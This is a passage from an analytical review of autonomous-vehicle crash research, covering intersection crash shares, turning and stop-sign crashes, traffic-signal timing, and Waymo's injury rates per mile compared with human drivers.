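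A San Francisco sample allows a better comparison because it includes crashes in which people were driving the same test cars. *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crash Severity under Autonomous and Conventional Driving* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2022) divides 180 crashes from May 2018 to March 2021 by driving mode. In 96, the vehicle was driving itself or had been until the safety driver took over just before the crash. In the other 84, a person had been driving for some time.

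| San Francisco test cars | Autonomous mode (96) | Conventional mode (84) |
|---|---|---|
| At an intersection | 63 (66%) | 56 (67%) |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or similar involved | 18 (19%) | 26 (31%) |
| Test car turning | 12 (13%) | 31 (37%) |
| Rear-end crash | 57 (59%) | 34 (40%) |

The share of crashes at intersections is the same in both columns. This suggests that intersections account for so many of the Californian crashes because the test cars spent their time on dense city streets, whether driven manually or by automation. The sample is too small to rule out a difference of about 14 percentage points in either direction, and companies may have used manual driving for particular trips or districts. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that automation itself moved crashes to intersections.

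The lower share of crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists in autonomous mode may be largely due to the many rear-end crashes in that mode, which reduce the share of every other type. If none of the rear-end crashes involved a pedestrian or cyclist, leaving them out closes most of the gap, with pedestrians or cyclists involved in 18 of the remaining 39 crashes in autonomous mode (46 percent) and 26 of the remaining 50 in conventional mode (52 percent).

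National data give a lower share for intersections. In *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025) used an algorithm to group 2,380 federal reports up to July 2024 into four clusters of similar crashes. Three clusters consisted mainly of Teslas with driver assistance on fast roads. The fourth was mainly Level 4 vehicles, on streets with an average speed limit of 28 miles per hour. In that cluster, 47 percent of the crashes were at intersections, and the automated vehicle had stopped beforehand in 40 percent. Palit and colleagues suggest that the stops might reflect problems in recognising the surroundings, but a red light is a simpler explanation for many of them.

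The paper also reports association rules, which are patterns in which crashes with one feature tend to have another. In one rule, 94 percent of crashes that damaged a Cruise vehicle across its rear were at intersections. The paper gives this rule a "lift" of 9.2, meaning that such crashes were at intersections 9.2 times as often as crashes in general. But if 47 percent of the cluster was at intersections, the lift should be about 2. A lift of 9.2 would require a base rate of about 10 percent, so the calculation may have used a different set of crashes. The rule is believable, but the association is much weaker than a lift of 9.2 implies.

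### The comparison with 39,270 human-driven crashes

*Road User-Automated Vehicle Expectancies, Interactions, and Safety* (Andriola, Chitturi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that intersections are harder for automated vehicles. The report was written for a research centre funded by the US Department of Transportation. It combines Californian crash reports from 2014 to 2023 with federal reports from 2021 to 2023. Removing duplicates, crashes under manual control and crashes involving companies other than Waymo and Cruise left 555 crashes. For human drivers, the report uses a federal sample of police-reported crashes from 2016 to 2021 in urban areas of 13 western states. The sample's 39,270 records represent about 4.7 million crashes.

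The study compared the order of events in crashes as well as totals. Each crash became a sequence, such as "automated vehicle turns right, stops, yields, second vehicle hits it". A computer scored the difference between two sequences by the edits needed to turn one into the other, with one point for adding or deleting an event and two for replacing one. Two crashes that differed only in that one vehicle slowed before it stopped were therefore one point apart. A clustering program then grouped the most similar crashes, producing 13 clusters for the automated vehicles and 16 for the human drivers.

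| | Automated (555) | Human-driven (39,270) |
|---|---|---|
| At an intersection | 68.5% | 34.9% |
| Only one vehicle involved | 6.6% | 28.7% |
| A vehicle had stopped beforehand | 26.3% | 13.3% |
| In the left-turn group | 7.5% | 13.7% |
| Commonest collision in left turns | Rear-end (83.3%) | Angle (68.9%) |
| Commonest collision in right turns | Rear-end (88.9%) | Angle (60.7%) |

Andriola and colleagues interpret the first row as showing that intersections are much more challenging for automated vehicles, "despite likely differences in exposure". Those differences could account for the whole gap. Waymo and Cruise drove mostly in dense city centres, with an intersection every hundred metres or so. The human-driver sample covers all kinds of urban areas across 13 states, including suburbs where intersections are far apart. When people drove the San Francisco test cars, 67 percent of their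 crashes were at intersections, nearly double the share in the human-driver sample.

The boundary of an intersection may also differ between the two files. The federal coding scheme separates crashes in an intersection from crashes related to one, such as a rear-end crash in the queue. Where the boundary is drawn can greatly change the share, which in Li and colleagues' figures is 62 percent with the approaches and 11 percent without them.

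Andriola and colleagues also found clusters of pedestrian and cyclist crashes only in the human data. They suggest that automated vehicles may be more cautious around people, or may see them better. Only 18 of the 555 crashes, or 3.2 percent, were of this kind. The smallest automated cluster held about 11 crashes, so these 18 could have formed a cluster if they had happened in similar ways. The lack of a cluster shows that these crashes were few or varied, but it doesn't show that automated vehicles rarely hit people relative to the distance they drive.

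The count of 18 also looks too low. Ren and colleagues found as many in only 96 crashes from one city, nearly all involving Waymo or Cruise. Cyclists, pedestrians, scooter riders and skateboarders accounted for 8 percent of Song and colleagues' 168 crashes, or about 13. Unless the later years added hardly any such crashes, the method missed some or used a narrower definition. The finding that automated vehicles hit fewer people may well be right, but this clustering is weak evidence for it.

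### Why a high share can go with a low rate

The share of a fleet's crashes that happen at intersections is the number of crashes there divided by all its crashes, while the rate is that number divided by the distance driven. If the fleet avoids most other crashes, the share can rise even if the fleet also crashes less often at intersections.

Suppose human drivers have 200 crashes in 100 million miles, 80 of them at intersections. A robotaxi fleet drives the same distance on the same streets and has 50 crashes, 35 of them at intersections. Intersections then account for 70 percent of the fleet's crashes, compared with 40 percent of the human drivers' crashes, even though the fleet has 56 percent fewer crashes there. The fleet's percentage is higher because its crashes are reduced even more elsewhere, by 88 percent.

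The general relation is simple:

share ratio = rate ratio for one kind of crash ÷ rate ratio for all crashes

In the Wisconsin comparison, 68.5 percent of automated-vehicle crashes happened at intersections, compared with 34.9 percent of human-driven crashes, a ratio of 1.96. If the two samples were otherwise comparable, automated vehicles would have more intersection crashes per mile only if their overall crash rate were above 51 percent of the human rate, and would have fewer if it were below that.

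Waymo's data on injury crashes through June 2026 show the effect. The totals below are calculated from its published rates, and the shares are calculated from those totals.

| Crashes with any injury | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Change in rate | Share of human total | Share of Waymo total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle-to-vehicle intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% | 39% | 8% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% | 17% | 48% |
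| All types | 1,023 | 182 | −82% | 100% | 100% |

Waymo has about half as many rear-end crashes per mile as human drivers, but a study that compared only each crash type's share of the total could easily suggest that Waymo has a particular problem with them.

The published table does not separate crashes by whether they happened at an intersection, but the totals still allow a comparison. Waymo had 182 injury crashes. Even if all of them happened at intersections, that is fewer than half of the 404 that the benchmark predicts from conflicts between vehicles at intersections alone. If the benchmark is sound, Waymo's cars therefore have fewer injury crashes at intersections per mile than human drivers do. The Wisconsin finding mixes supervised test cars with driverless ones and counts very minor contacts, so it does not show that robotaxis do worse than people at intersections.

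The bound applies to all injury crashes combined. It cannot be applied to pedestrians and cyclists at intersections because Waymo's table does not break down their crashes by location.

### Left and right turns

Turning is harder than driving straight, particularly around people. A driver turning left must judge a gap in oncoming traffic and then give way to anyone crossing the street the driver is entering. A driver turning right often looks left for traffic while a pedestrian steps out from the right. Cyclists also face what road engineers call a right hook, when a car turns right across the path of a cyclist riding straight beside it.

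The automated vehicle was turning in 12 percent of crashes in Song and colleagues' data and 13 percent in the San Francisco sample. It was turning in seven (20 percent) of the 35 crashes with vulnerable road users in Kutela's data. That count is compatible with a true share of about 8 to 37 percent, so crashes with vulnerable road users may or may not involve turns more often than other crashes do. Only three of the 20 cyclist crashes that Li and colleagues found were in the scenario where the vehicle was manoeuvring, which includes turning. None of these studies includes the number of turns the vehicles made, so the risk of a crash per turn can't be calculated from them.

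In San Francisco, the test car was turning in 37 percent of crashes under manual driving, nearly three times the share in autonomous mode, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Safety drivers may have taken over well before difficult turns, or human drivers may have turned less carefully. The many rear-end crashes in autonomous mode also lower the share that involved turning.

Comparisons with the general driving population seem to disagree about turns. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), as summarised by Jang (2026) in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, matched 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assistance vehicles with human-driven ones under similar conditions and found that crashes were 1.98 times as frequent for the automated group when turning. Jang found the opposite for crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, typically in a left turn across oncoming traffic. The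 share of driverless vehicles' crashes that were of this type was 0.23 to 0.46 times the share for human drivers.

Jang does not try to reconcile the two results, noting that the study designs address different questions. The Wisconsin data suggest how both could be true. In the 76 crashes in their left- and right-turn groups, the automated vehicle usually stopped or yielded partway through the turn and another driver hit it from behind. In one Waymo narrative, the car moved off when the light turned green, stopped for oncoming traffic and was struck from behind at about 5 miles per hour. Such a crash counts as a turning crash if coders classify it by what the vehicle was doing, but not if they look for crossing paths. A cautious vehicle can therefore have many of these crashes and very few collisions with oncoming cars.

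One weakness of Jang's result is that a language model assigned the crash types. Its labels agreed with the reports' structured fields in 74 percent of the cases where those fields allowed a check. The fields couldn't be used to check turns across a path, because the point of contact doesn't show which way each vehicle was heading. Jang therefore also counted every crash between motor vehicles in which either one was turning left or making a U-turn. The share of these crashes was still 0.57 to 0.76 times the human share, but the ratio rose to 1.24 when he reweighted the human crashes to match the conditions in which automated vehicles drive. Fewer turns across oncoming traffic is the likelier reading, but it depends partly on the model's coding.

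These turning results cover only collisions between vehicles. Jang's scheme, like Waymo's, excludes crashes with pedestrians and cyclists before sorting the rest by turning movement. The caution that leads to rear-end crashes should also help people on crosswalks, but the turning results don't measure that. Andriola and colleagues suggest that future research examine yielding to pedestrians during a turn as a possible cause of rear-end crashes, but say they did not see it in the narratives they reviewed. Kutela's ten rear-end collisions with vehicles yielding to pedestrians show that yielding does lead to such crashes, but not how many happened during a turn.

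### Stop signs

Road users have to judge more for themselves at a stop sign than at a traffic light. At an all-way stop, they have to work out who arrived first and whether the others intend to wait. Among the intersection-area crashes for which Li and colleagues knew the type of traffic control, about a quarter happened at stop signs. In the Wisconsin data, stop signs were present in 25 percent of the crashes in which another vehicle hit a slowing automated vehicle, compared with 10.5 percent of all automated-vehicle crashes.

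Andriola and colleagues infer that automated vehicles struggle with the rules at stop signs. They may be right, but any vehicle that obeys a stop sign has to slow down, so crashes that begin with slowing will cluster there regardless of who or what is driving. A better test would compare automated and human drivers at the same stop signs.

Reports of crossing-path crashes mostly describe a human driver breaking the rules. Li and colleagues examined 15 of these crashes in detail and attributed nine to another driver who ran a stop sign (five) or a red light (four). Ten of the 15 happened at night. In 21 of the 36 crossing crashes in the Wisconsin data, the automated vehicle was going straight when another vehicle ran a sign or light and hit it. The operators wrote these accounts, but the claim that a driver ran a red light is fairly definite.

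Andriola and colleagues conclude that automated vehicles need to anticipate such violations better. Jang's data suggest that driverless vehicles already do so in some cases. In crashes between vehicles going straight on crossing roads, the driverless vehicle had stopped before impact 20 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent for human-driven vehicles. The most obvious explanation is that it had detected the other vehicle coming.

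### Blocked views and the San Francisco cyclist of 2024

Large vehicles and parked cars can hide a person until the last moment, which engineers call occlusion. Parked cars blocked the view in about half of the crossing-path crashes that Li and colleagues analysed. Their analysis covers what the human driver could see, not what the automated vehicle's sensors could detect. They recommend that cities plan parking near intersections to keep drivers' views clear, which would also help pedestrians and cyclists. But parked cars are so common in San Francisco that their presence alone explains little. On-street parking was present at 84 percent of the autonomous-mode crashes there and 87 percent of the conventional ones.

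A moving vehicle can also block the view, as in a collision in San Francisco's Potrero Hill district on 6 February 2024. According to Waymo's statement to the press, one of its driverless cars stopped completely at a four-way intersection, and an oncoming truck drove through. The car moved off when its turn came, and a cyclist who had been following the truck, hidden behind it, crossed into the car's path. The car braked hard once the cyclist was in full view but could not avoid the collision. Waymo said it called the police and that the cyclist left with minor scratches.

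The statement doesn't mention a turn. But a cyclist who followed an oncoming truck straight through would normally have passed the Waymo on its left, so either the cyclist or the Waymo was probably turning. If the cyclist turned left without stopping, the cyclist broke the rules of an all-way stop, but a better driver might still have been able to avoid the crash.

If the car pulled away at 1.5 metres per second squared, it would have covered less than a metre in the first second and 3 metres in two seconds, reaching about 7 miles per hour. From that speed, it could have stopped within about 1.5 metres, including the distance travelled during a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. The cyclist must therefore have appeared very close to the car's path. A cyclist at 10 miles per hour covers 4.5 metres in a second, so if the car had waited one more second for the space behind the truck to clear, the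 cyclist would probably have been in plain view before the car moved. A careful human driver might have waited, or might have set off at once, as many do when their turn comes.

This small crash would appear under a different heading in almost every scheme:

| Way of classifying | Where the 2024 collision belongs |
|---|---|
| By place | At an intersection |
| Kutela's involvement | Direct |
| Waymo's crash types | Cyclist, if it counts as an injury crash |
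| Typology used by Li and colleagues | Cyclist |
| Jang's crash types | Pedestrian, cyclist, scooter rider or animal |
| Field in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* | Multiple-vehicle collision |

Only the first heading shows that the crash happened at a junction, and none records the truck. To find similar crashes, a researcher would have to read every cyclist crash narrative and look for something that blocked the view.

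### Lanes, cycle lanes and pavements

Ren and colleagues also linked their 180 crashes to city data on each street to find which features were associated with injury. They reported odds ratios, which compare the odds of injury in crashes with and without a feature. A cycle lane was associated with odds of injury 1.22 times as high in autonomous mode and 1.42 times as high in conventional mode. In conventional mode, the odds were also 1.19 times as high on streets with more than two lanes and 1.22 times as high in crashes that involved turning, but neither feature had a significant effect in autonomous mode.

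These figures measure how severe crashes were, not how likely they were. Streets with cycle lanes have more cyclists, and a cyclist is more likely than a driver to be hurt in a collision. A cycle lane could therefore reduce the number of crashes and still raise the share that cause injury.

The results are also far less certain than the paper suggests. It gives a 95 percent interval of 1.08 to 1.38 for cycle lanes in autonomous mode, but only 22 of the 96 crashes caused an injury and 26 happened on a street with a cycle lane. With numbers that small, a standard calculation gives an interval of about 0.4 to 3.3 at best, however the injuries were divided between streets with and without cycle lanes. The model's starting assumptions were too loose to account for the narrower interval. The data are therefore compatible with more injuries, fewer injuries or no difference on streets with cycle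 lanes. The same doubt applies to the results for lanes and turning.

The paper reports in its discussion that crosswalks on both sides of the road raised the odds of injury by 27 percent in autonomous mode, but the variable in its tables is sidewalks. Only five of the 96 crashes happened on streets without a sidewalk on both sides, so the comparison depends on those five.

Li and colleagues found an association between cycle lanes without physical separation and crashes in which another driver hit an automated vehicle that had slowed to yield. The association is based on fewer than ten crashes and concerns damage to the car, not harm to cyclists, so it would be of little help to a city deciding where to build a protected cycle lane. The reports could be more useful for that decision if researchers recorded, for each cyclist crash, whether the rider was in a cycle lane and whether the automated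 vehicle was crossing it.

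## Traffic signals and their settings

Street images can show, years after a crash, whether a street had a cycle lane or a corner had a traffic light, but not what colour the light was at impact or how the city had timed it. In crash studies, "traffic signals" listed as a factor nearly always means only that a light was there.

| Question | Who could answer it | How often crash studies answer it |
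|---|---|---|
| Was there a light? | Anyone with the location and a street image | Often |
| What colour was it? | The operator, from the vehicle's recordings | Sometimes, from the narrative |
| How was it timed? | The agency that runs the signal | Almost never |

The presence of a traffic signal is weak evidence of danger, because engineers install signals where traffic is heavy and many people cross. In Kutela, Das and Dadashova's Californian data, 59 percent of the 252 crashes happened at intersections with signals. Whether that share is worrying or reassuring depends on what proportion of the intersections the test cars drove through had signals, which none of the crash studies reports.

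### The 606 Californian crashes

A larger study links traffic signals with the more harmful types of crash, especially for people riding two-wheeled vehicles. For *Analyzing Autonomous Vehicle Collision Types to Support Sustainable Transportation Systems*, Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban (2024) manually transcribed 606 crash reports from September 2014 to September 2023. A person was driving the test car in 279 of the crashes. They then looked for circumstances associated with each type of collision, using association rules and a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the crashes by yes-or-no questions.

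The paper's table lists 284 crashes (47 percent) at a signal and 322 (53 percent) without one, but the text gives 53 percent as the share of intersection crashes that were at signals. This is probably a slip, since 53 percent matches the share of all crashes without a signal.

| Type of collision | Light present (284) | No light (322) |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 57.4% | 45.0% |
| Sideswipe | 22.2% | 24.2% |
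| Broadside | 9.9% | 5.6% |
| Head-on | 5.6% | 10.3% |
| Hit an object | 2.1% | 9.0% |

In a broadside collision, one vehicle runs into the side of another. About 28 of the roughly 45 broadside crashes happened at traffic lights. According to Kohanpour and colleagues, the other driver started most of these crashes by running a red light or ignoring the right of way. Of the 55 crashes with two-wheelers, which include motorcycles, 14 (about 25 percent) were broadside, compared with about 6 percent of the other crashes.

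Only about three in ten broadside crashes injured anyone, according to a table by Kohanpour and colleagues, although their text says that most injured motorcyclists, cyclists or scooter users. Broadside crashes made up 14 of the 95 injury crashes, after correcting the table's swapped labels for injury and property damage. (Only the corrected order reproduces the overall share of rear-end crashes.) The injury rate for broadside crashes was still about twice the 15.7 percent rate for all 606 crashes. The 14 broadside crashes that injured someone are not necessarily the same as the 14 that involved a two-wheeler.

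Rear-end crashes made up 61 of the 95 injury crashes, far more than broadside crashes did. They are also more common at traffic lights, where cars wait in queues.

The published table does not show how many of the injuries happened at traffic lights, but it allows an estimate. If each type of collision were equally likely to hurt someone with or without a light, about 17 percent of the crashes at lights and about 14 percent of the others would have caused an injury. The difference is small, and the estimate does not account for speed. The high-risk locations named in the abstract are complex intersections *without* lights. The study supports the narrower claim that collisions between crossing vehicles make up a larger share of crashes at lights and hurt people more often than most other types do.

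The researchers weighted rare types of crash to count as much as common ones, so the decision tree's probabilities describe an artificial set of crashes in which broadside collisions are as common as rear-end ones. For a moving automated vehicle at a signal, with the other vehicle going straight, the tree gives a probability of 71 to 79 percent that the crash was broadside. In the unweighted data, 12 percent of crashes were broadside when the automated vehicle was going straight and 21 percent when it was turning left.

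### The 290 crashes and the street images

In *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, He, Xia and Dai (2025) concluded that a lack of traffic control made crashes worse, which is nearly the opposite conclusion about signals. They used Google Street View to record whether the locations of 290 Californian crashes from January 2019 to August 2022 had a signal, a sign or no traffic control. They then trained a program to predict whether each crash had damaged a vehicle.

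Looking up the traffic control is better than searching the narratives for it, because the lookup works even when the operator never mentions the light. The study's outcome measure is less useful because it counts damage as minor as a scratched bumper but leaves out injury, so a cyclist could be badly hurt in a crash that falls into the milder group.

The program also had few no-damage crashes to learn from, only 31 of the 290. The published accuracy figures for the original data fit only a test set of 81 crashes with damage and 6 without, with all 6 classified wrongly. He and colleagues then added artificial no-damage crashes by interpolating between real ones, a common way to correct an imbalance, and accuracy on the two groups became much more even. But the new figures imply a test set with 76 no-damage crashes, and only 31 real ones exist, so the program was mostly recognising artificial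 crashes. The result on traffic control comes from this second version and is too weak to contradict or support the 606-crash study.

The same three researchers collected more informative data in Wuhan, China, where observers rode in driverless taxis for two weeks and noted 367 emergency braking events. Judging by the researchers' published rules, about one in six was to avoid a pedestrian or cyclist. These events clustered on main roads in daylight. Signals appeared mainly in another group, in which the taxi braked because another vehicle rushed in front of it. This fits the Californian reports, in which the danger at a light often comes from a human driver trying to get through before it turns red.

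### What colour was the light, and for whom?

Knowing a signal's colour is more useful than knowing only that a signal was present. In several of the direct contacts in Kutela's study, a cyclist or scooter rider ran into an automated vehicle that was waiting at a red light. A car stopped at a red light does little to cause such a contact, unless it stopped in the rider's way. In about 8 of the 35 crashes with vulnerable road users, the vehicle was yielding at a signal.

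"Green" was among the ten words that most helped Kutela's classifiers identify crashes with a vulnerable road user. The ranking does not show why, but some of these crashes may happen when a queue begins to move. Kohanpour and colleagues found reports in which an automated vehicle was slow to pull away after the light turned green, and the driver behind hit it or tried to pass. If the vehicle was slow because someone was still crossing, the crash would be one of Kutela's indirect cases.

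When an operator writes that "the light was green", they nearly always mean the vehicle's light. At an ordinary American intersection, pedestrians crossing in front of a car with a green light have a "Don't Walk" sign. But pedestrians crossing the side street often have a "Walk" sign at the same time, and a car turning into that street must yield to them. Who had the right of way therefore depends on whether the car was going straight or turning. The forms have no question about the pedestrian's signal, so researchers would have to record it separately.

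Traffic signals can also fail. *Traffic Light Crash*, an article by the signal equipment supplier Traffic Control Corp, cites a New York State study that found 310 crashes linked to dark signals in five years, 78 percent of them right-angle collisions. A coder who relied on street images would still record all 310 under "light present".

### Which settings matter to people crossing

A city can change the risk at an existing signal by changing which movements get green together and how long each stage lasts. Traffic engineers have measured the effects on crashes involving human drivers, usually as a percentage reduction. Such a percentage applies to automated vehicles only if they meet the same conflict about as often, and if the mistake that the setting guards against causes a similar share of their crashes. The second condition is more doubtful, because much of the robotaxi record consists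 of contacts such as a person scraping a stationary robotaxi with a scooter, which would happen however the city timed the light.

#### Protected and permissive turns

Engineers call a left turn on a round green light permissive, because the driver must yield to oncoming traffic and to people crossing the side street. In a protected turn, the driver gets a green arrow while oncoming traffic and those pedestrians wait.

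Separating pedestrians from left-turning vehicles has a modest measured safety benefit for pedestrians, smaller than one would expect. In an evaluation for the Federal Highway Administration, Goughnour, Carter and colleagues (2018) compared crashes before and after cities added protected left turns, adjusting for changes that would have happened anyway. They found fewer injury crashes between vehicles but no statistically significant change in pedestrian crashes overall, though their results suggested a benefit at the busiest crossings.

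The argument that protected turn arrows make pedestrians safer is even weaker for automated vehicles. The arrow helps human drivers who miss a person on the crosswalk because they are looking for a gap in oncoming traffic. An automated vehicle's sensors cover the oncoming lane and the crosswalk at the same time, so this mistake should cause fewer of its crashes. The vehicle can still misjudge what a pedestrian will do, and a protected turn removes the need for that judgment.

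In the Wisconsin data, left-turn crashes were usually rear-end collisions with an automated vehicle that had stopped or yielded. A vehicle turning on a green arrow normally has nobody to stop for. Protected turns could therefore prevent a larger share of crashes for automated vehicles than for human drivers, although nobody has tested this. The benefit would go mostly to the people in the cars.

#### Leading pedestrian intervals

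A leading pedestrian interval gives pedestrians the "Walk" sign a few seconds before the cars beside them get a green light. By the time a driver can turn, the pedestrians are already in the crosswalk and easy to see. Goughnour and colleagues found about 13 percent fewer crashes between vehicles and pedestrians where Chicago, New York and Charlotte had introduced the interval.

Part of this benefit comes from making people visible to a driver who might not have looked, and that part should be smaller for a vehicle that had already detected the person at the kerb. The interval also establishes who goes first, which could matter just as much to software. Someone standing at a corner may or may not be about to cross, but their path is much easier to predict once they are walking. Prediction problems were the most common known cause in the disengagement reports that Khan and colleagues sorted.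 Pedestrians also no longer have to guess whether a smoothly approaching car will stop.

An effect in the same direction is therefore likely, but there is no good reason to expect it to be 13 percent. Waymo already reports far fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than its benchmark for human drivers, so 13 percent of the remaining crashes would be a small number, even across a large fleet.

#### Turns on red

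Most American intersections allow drivers to turn right at a red light after stopping and yielding. Many eastern states adopted this rule in the 1970s, when it was already common in the west, and researchers could compare crashes before and after. Preusser and colleagues (1982) found that crashes between right-turning vehicles and pedestrians at signals rose by about 40 to just over 100 percent, depending on the place, and those involving cyclists rose by about 70 to 120 percent. Crashes of this kind make up a small part of the total.

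Crashes during right turns on red are usually explained by drivers looking left and missing people on their right. An automated vehicle with sensors on all sides can detect people in both directions at once, so the old figures for human drivers are a poor guide to how often a robotaxi would hit someone while turning on red.

A driver waiting to turn on red usually creeps forward over the crosswalk to see past parked cars and waits there, so people with a "Walk" sign have to go around the car, sometimes into moving traffic. An automated vehicle whose view is blocked has the same reason to creep forward. Turning on red also removes much of the benefit of the leading pedestrian interval, because the car may legally enter the crosswalk while pedestrians have their head start. An operator could avoid both problems by programming its fleet never to turn on red, though this would make trips somewhat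 longer and try the patience of drivers behind.

#### Clearance time

Clearance time separates one movement from the next. For vehicles it consists of the yellow light and, at many intersections, a short period when every direction has red. A common engineering formula for the yellow is

yellow time = reaction time + speed ÷ (2 × comfortable deceleration)

The yellow lasts 3.2 seconds (1 + 44 ÷ 20) for a reaction time of 1 second, a deceleration of 10 feet per second squared and a speed of 30 miles per hour (44 feet per second). The all-red period lets a car that entered at the last moment clear the intersection. At that speed, a 20-foot car needs about 1.8 seconds to clear a 60-foot intersection.

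Retting, Chapline and Williams (2002) studied intersections on Long Island, New York, where engineers had changed the yellow and all-red times to match recommended values. Over three years, injury crashes fell by 12 percent relative to comparison sites, and crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists fell by 37 percent. Traffic Control Corp cites similar federal figures: 8 to 14 percent fewer crashes overall, 12 percent fewer injury crashes and 36 to 50 percent less red-light running.

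This effect is the most likely to carry over to crashes with robotaxis, at least for people in cars. The setting mainly protects against drivers who enter the intersection late, and when a late driver hits a robotaxi, that driver is usually human. Li and colleagues found a few such crashes, and a better-timed yellow would prevent some of them whether or not the other vehicle was automated. It would do less to keep robotaxis from hitting pedestrians, because robotaxis should seldom run a red light.

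Pedestrians have their own clearance time, shown by a flashing hand or countdown after "Walk". American engineers usually allow for a walking speed of 3.5 feet per second, which gives about 17 seconds for a 60-foot street. Someone who walks at 2.5 feet per second needs 24 seconds, so if they step off the curb just as "Walk" ends, they can still be in the road 7 seconds after the clearance time ends. A human driver whose light has just turned green may start without noticing them. An automated vehicle should notice and wait, which protects the pedestrian, but the slow start annoys the driver behind.

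Pedestrians might also behave differently if they expect an automated vehicle to wait. He and colleagues asked 223 pedestrians and cyclists in Wuhan how likely they were to hurry across when the green was about to end and cars were queuing at the crosswalk. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average "aggressiveness" was 3.73 when facing automated vehicles and 3.68 when facing human drivers. Across the three situations in the survey, the difference between vehicle types was not statistically significant. The averages leave out everyone who answered 1 or 2, so they describe only people who were at least moderately likely to hurry and don't show how common such people were.

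### How to link a crash to the timing of a light

No published study appears to have matched crashes of automated vehicles to the timing of the signals where they happened. Even for human drivers, such work is fairly new. Many modern signal controllers log each change of light and each time a detector in the road senses a vehicle. Cities use these logs mainly to keep traffic moving. *Crash Modification Factors for Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures* (Cesme, Bonneson and colleagues, 2026), published by the National Academies, uses crash records to estimate how retiming signals based on such data affects safety. It cites a 2020 study that used real-time traffic and signal data to predict injuries at signalised intersections. Kutela, who co-wrote that study, has also studied crashes of automated vehicles.

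Joining the halves would take four steps, and a Waymo crash in Phoenix, Arizona, shows where each one fails. According to the federal report reproduced as Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13979*, the Waymo was facing south at a red light at 9:57 p.m. one night in January 2026, with its left indicator on. When the light turned green, it moved forward and stopped to yield to oncoming traffic before an unprotected left turn. The Waymo and a passenger car collided, and nobody reported an injury. Although the crash did not involve a pedestrian or cyclist, the report's narrative describes the signal in unusual detail.

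| Step | What a researcher needs | What the Phoenix report provides |
|---|---|---|
| Locate the crash | The intersection and approach | City and direction, with the streets blacked out |
| Match it to the signal inventory | The signal's identity and the timing plan in force that day | A light was present and the left turn was unprotected |
| Recover the phase at that second | The exact time and the controller's log | The hour and minute, but not the day |
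| Find comparable passages without a crash | Records of other vehicles making the same turn | Nothing |

Without the street names, a researcher can't locate the crash from the public report alone. A police report or news story may name the intersection, but minor crashes often have neither. California's older OL 316 reports give the location, so they are a better starting point for this purpose than the federal reports.

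A crash can be matched to a signal's settings using the city's inventory, which lists its signals and their timing plans. The plan at ten in the evening may differ from the one at rush hour, and the city may have changed both since the crash. The Phoenix narrative describes the left turn as unprotected, but only at the moment when the Waymo was waiting. At some intersections the green arrow comes later in the same cycle, so the turn is permissive at first and then protected.

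Work on human drivers is most useful for recovering the signal phase. The National Academies report describes how Lavrenz and colleagues (2016) detected red-light running at an intersection in Indiana. They used the wire loop under the road at the stop line, which switches on when a car arrives and off when it leaves. They counted a car as running the light if it both arrived and left after the light had turned red, and they checked the method against video.

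A similar search might find the Phoenix crash by looking for a car that waits in the left-turn lane through red, leaves the stop line at green and is followed by an unusual interruption in traffic. But the date is missing, which leaves 31 possible evenings. A time to the nearest minute is also too coarse on its own, since a signal with a 90-second cycle can go from red to green to yellow within one minute. The loop also can't distinguish a robotaxi from any other car or show whether someone was on the crosswalk.

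**Finding passages without a crash.** This step would turn a description of crashes into an estimate of risk. Suppose that automated vehicles had hit 20 people while turning left at signals, 15 of them on permissive turns and 5 on protected ones. Permissive turns would look three times as dangerous. But if the vehicles had met someone on the crosswalk during 90,000 permissive turns and only 10,000 protected ones, the rates would be 1.7 and 5 per 10,000 encounters, and the protected turns would be the riskier ones. (That could happen if the people they met were crossing against the signal and the vehicles did not expect them.)

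Cesme and colleagues avoided part of this problem by starting from the signals instead of the crashes. According to the National Academies report, they chose six signal systems that used the detailed logs and six that did not, recorded the timing, traffic volume and layout of each, and then collected the crashes there. This method produces enough crashes to compare for human drivers. A dozen signal systems would probably yield very few automated-vehicle crashes with pedestrians, so a similar study of automated vehicles would have to cover whole cities or several years.

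Even ordinary encounters with some signal settings are rare. In a field study of automated shuttles for the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), researchers wanted to know how the shuttles responded when a light turned yellow as they approached. This happened in only one of 55 usable approaches. At that rate, collecting 100 such cases, with or without a pedestrian present, would take about 5,500 approaches.

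Robotaxi operators could answer the question much more easily. Their vehicles have to recognise the colour of every light they meet, and they track the people around them, so the companies' recordings could provide the signal colour and exact second of a crash, along with the passages in which nothing happened. The recordings that California can now demand after a test vehicle's collision should usually show the light and often the pedestrian's signal too. However, the city would still have to provide the timing plan, and the rule does not cover the thousands of turns in which nobody was hit.

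## Crash rates per mile and the comparison with human drivers

Operators don't publish how many turns their robotaxis make without hitting anyone, so researchers divide crashes by miles driven, a cruder measure. Crash counts alone can be very misleading while a fleet is growing. In the federal reports that Teoh and colleagues coded, Waymo's driverless cars had 16 crashes in 2023 that were at least possibly police-reportable, and 47 in 2024. But the distance they drove rose from 9.1 million to 40 million miles, so the crash rate fell by a third, from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles.

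Miles driven are one measure of exposure, the amount of activity in which a crash could occur. Federal rules require companies to report their crashes but not their miles. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily and other companies do not, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate those companies' crash rates. All the current rates for crashes with pedestrians and cyclists are therefore for Waymo's vehicles.

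### Waymo's figures through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles in five areas: Phoenix (92.1 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82.4 million), Los Angeles (67.1 million), Austin (21.1 million) and Atlanta (8.6 million). The company compares its injury crashes over that distance with a human benchmark, the number it would expect if human drivers had covered the same distance in the same places. It counts any crash in which someone was reportedly injured, however slightly.

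| Injury crashes involving | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Waymo per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 7 | 93 | 0.03 | 0.34 | −93% |
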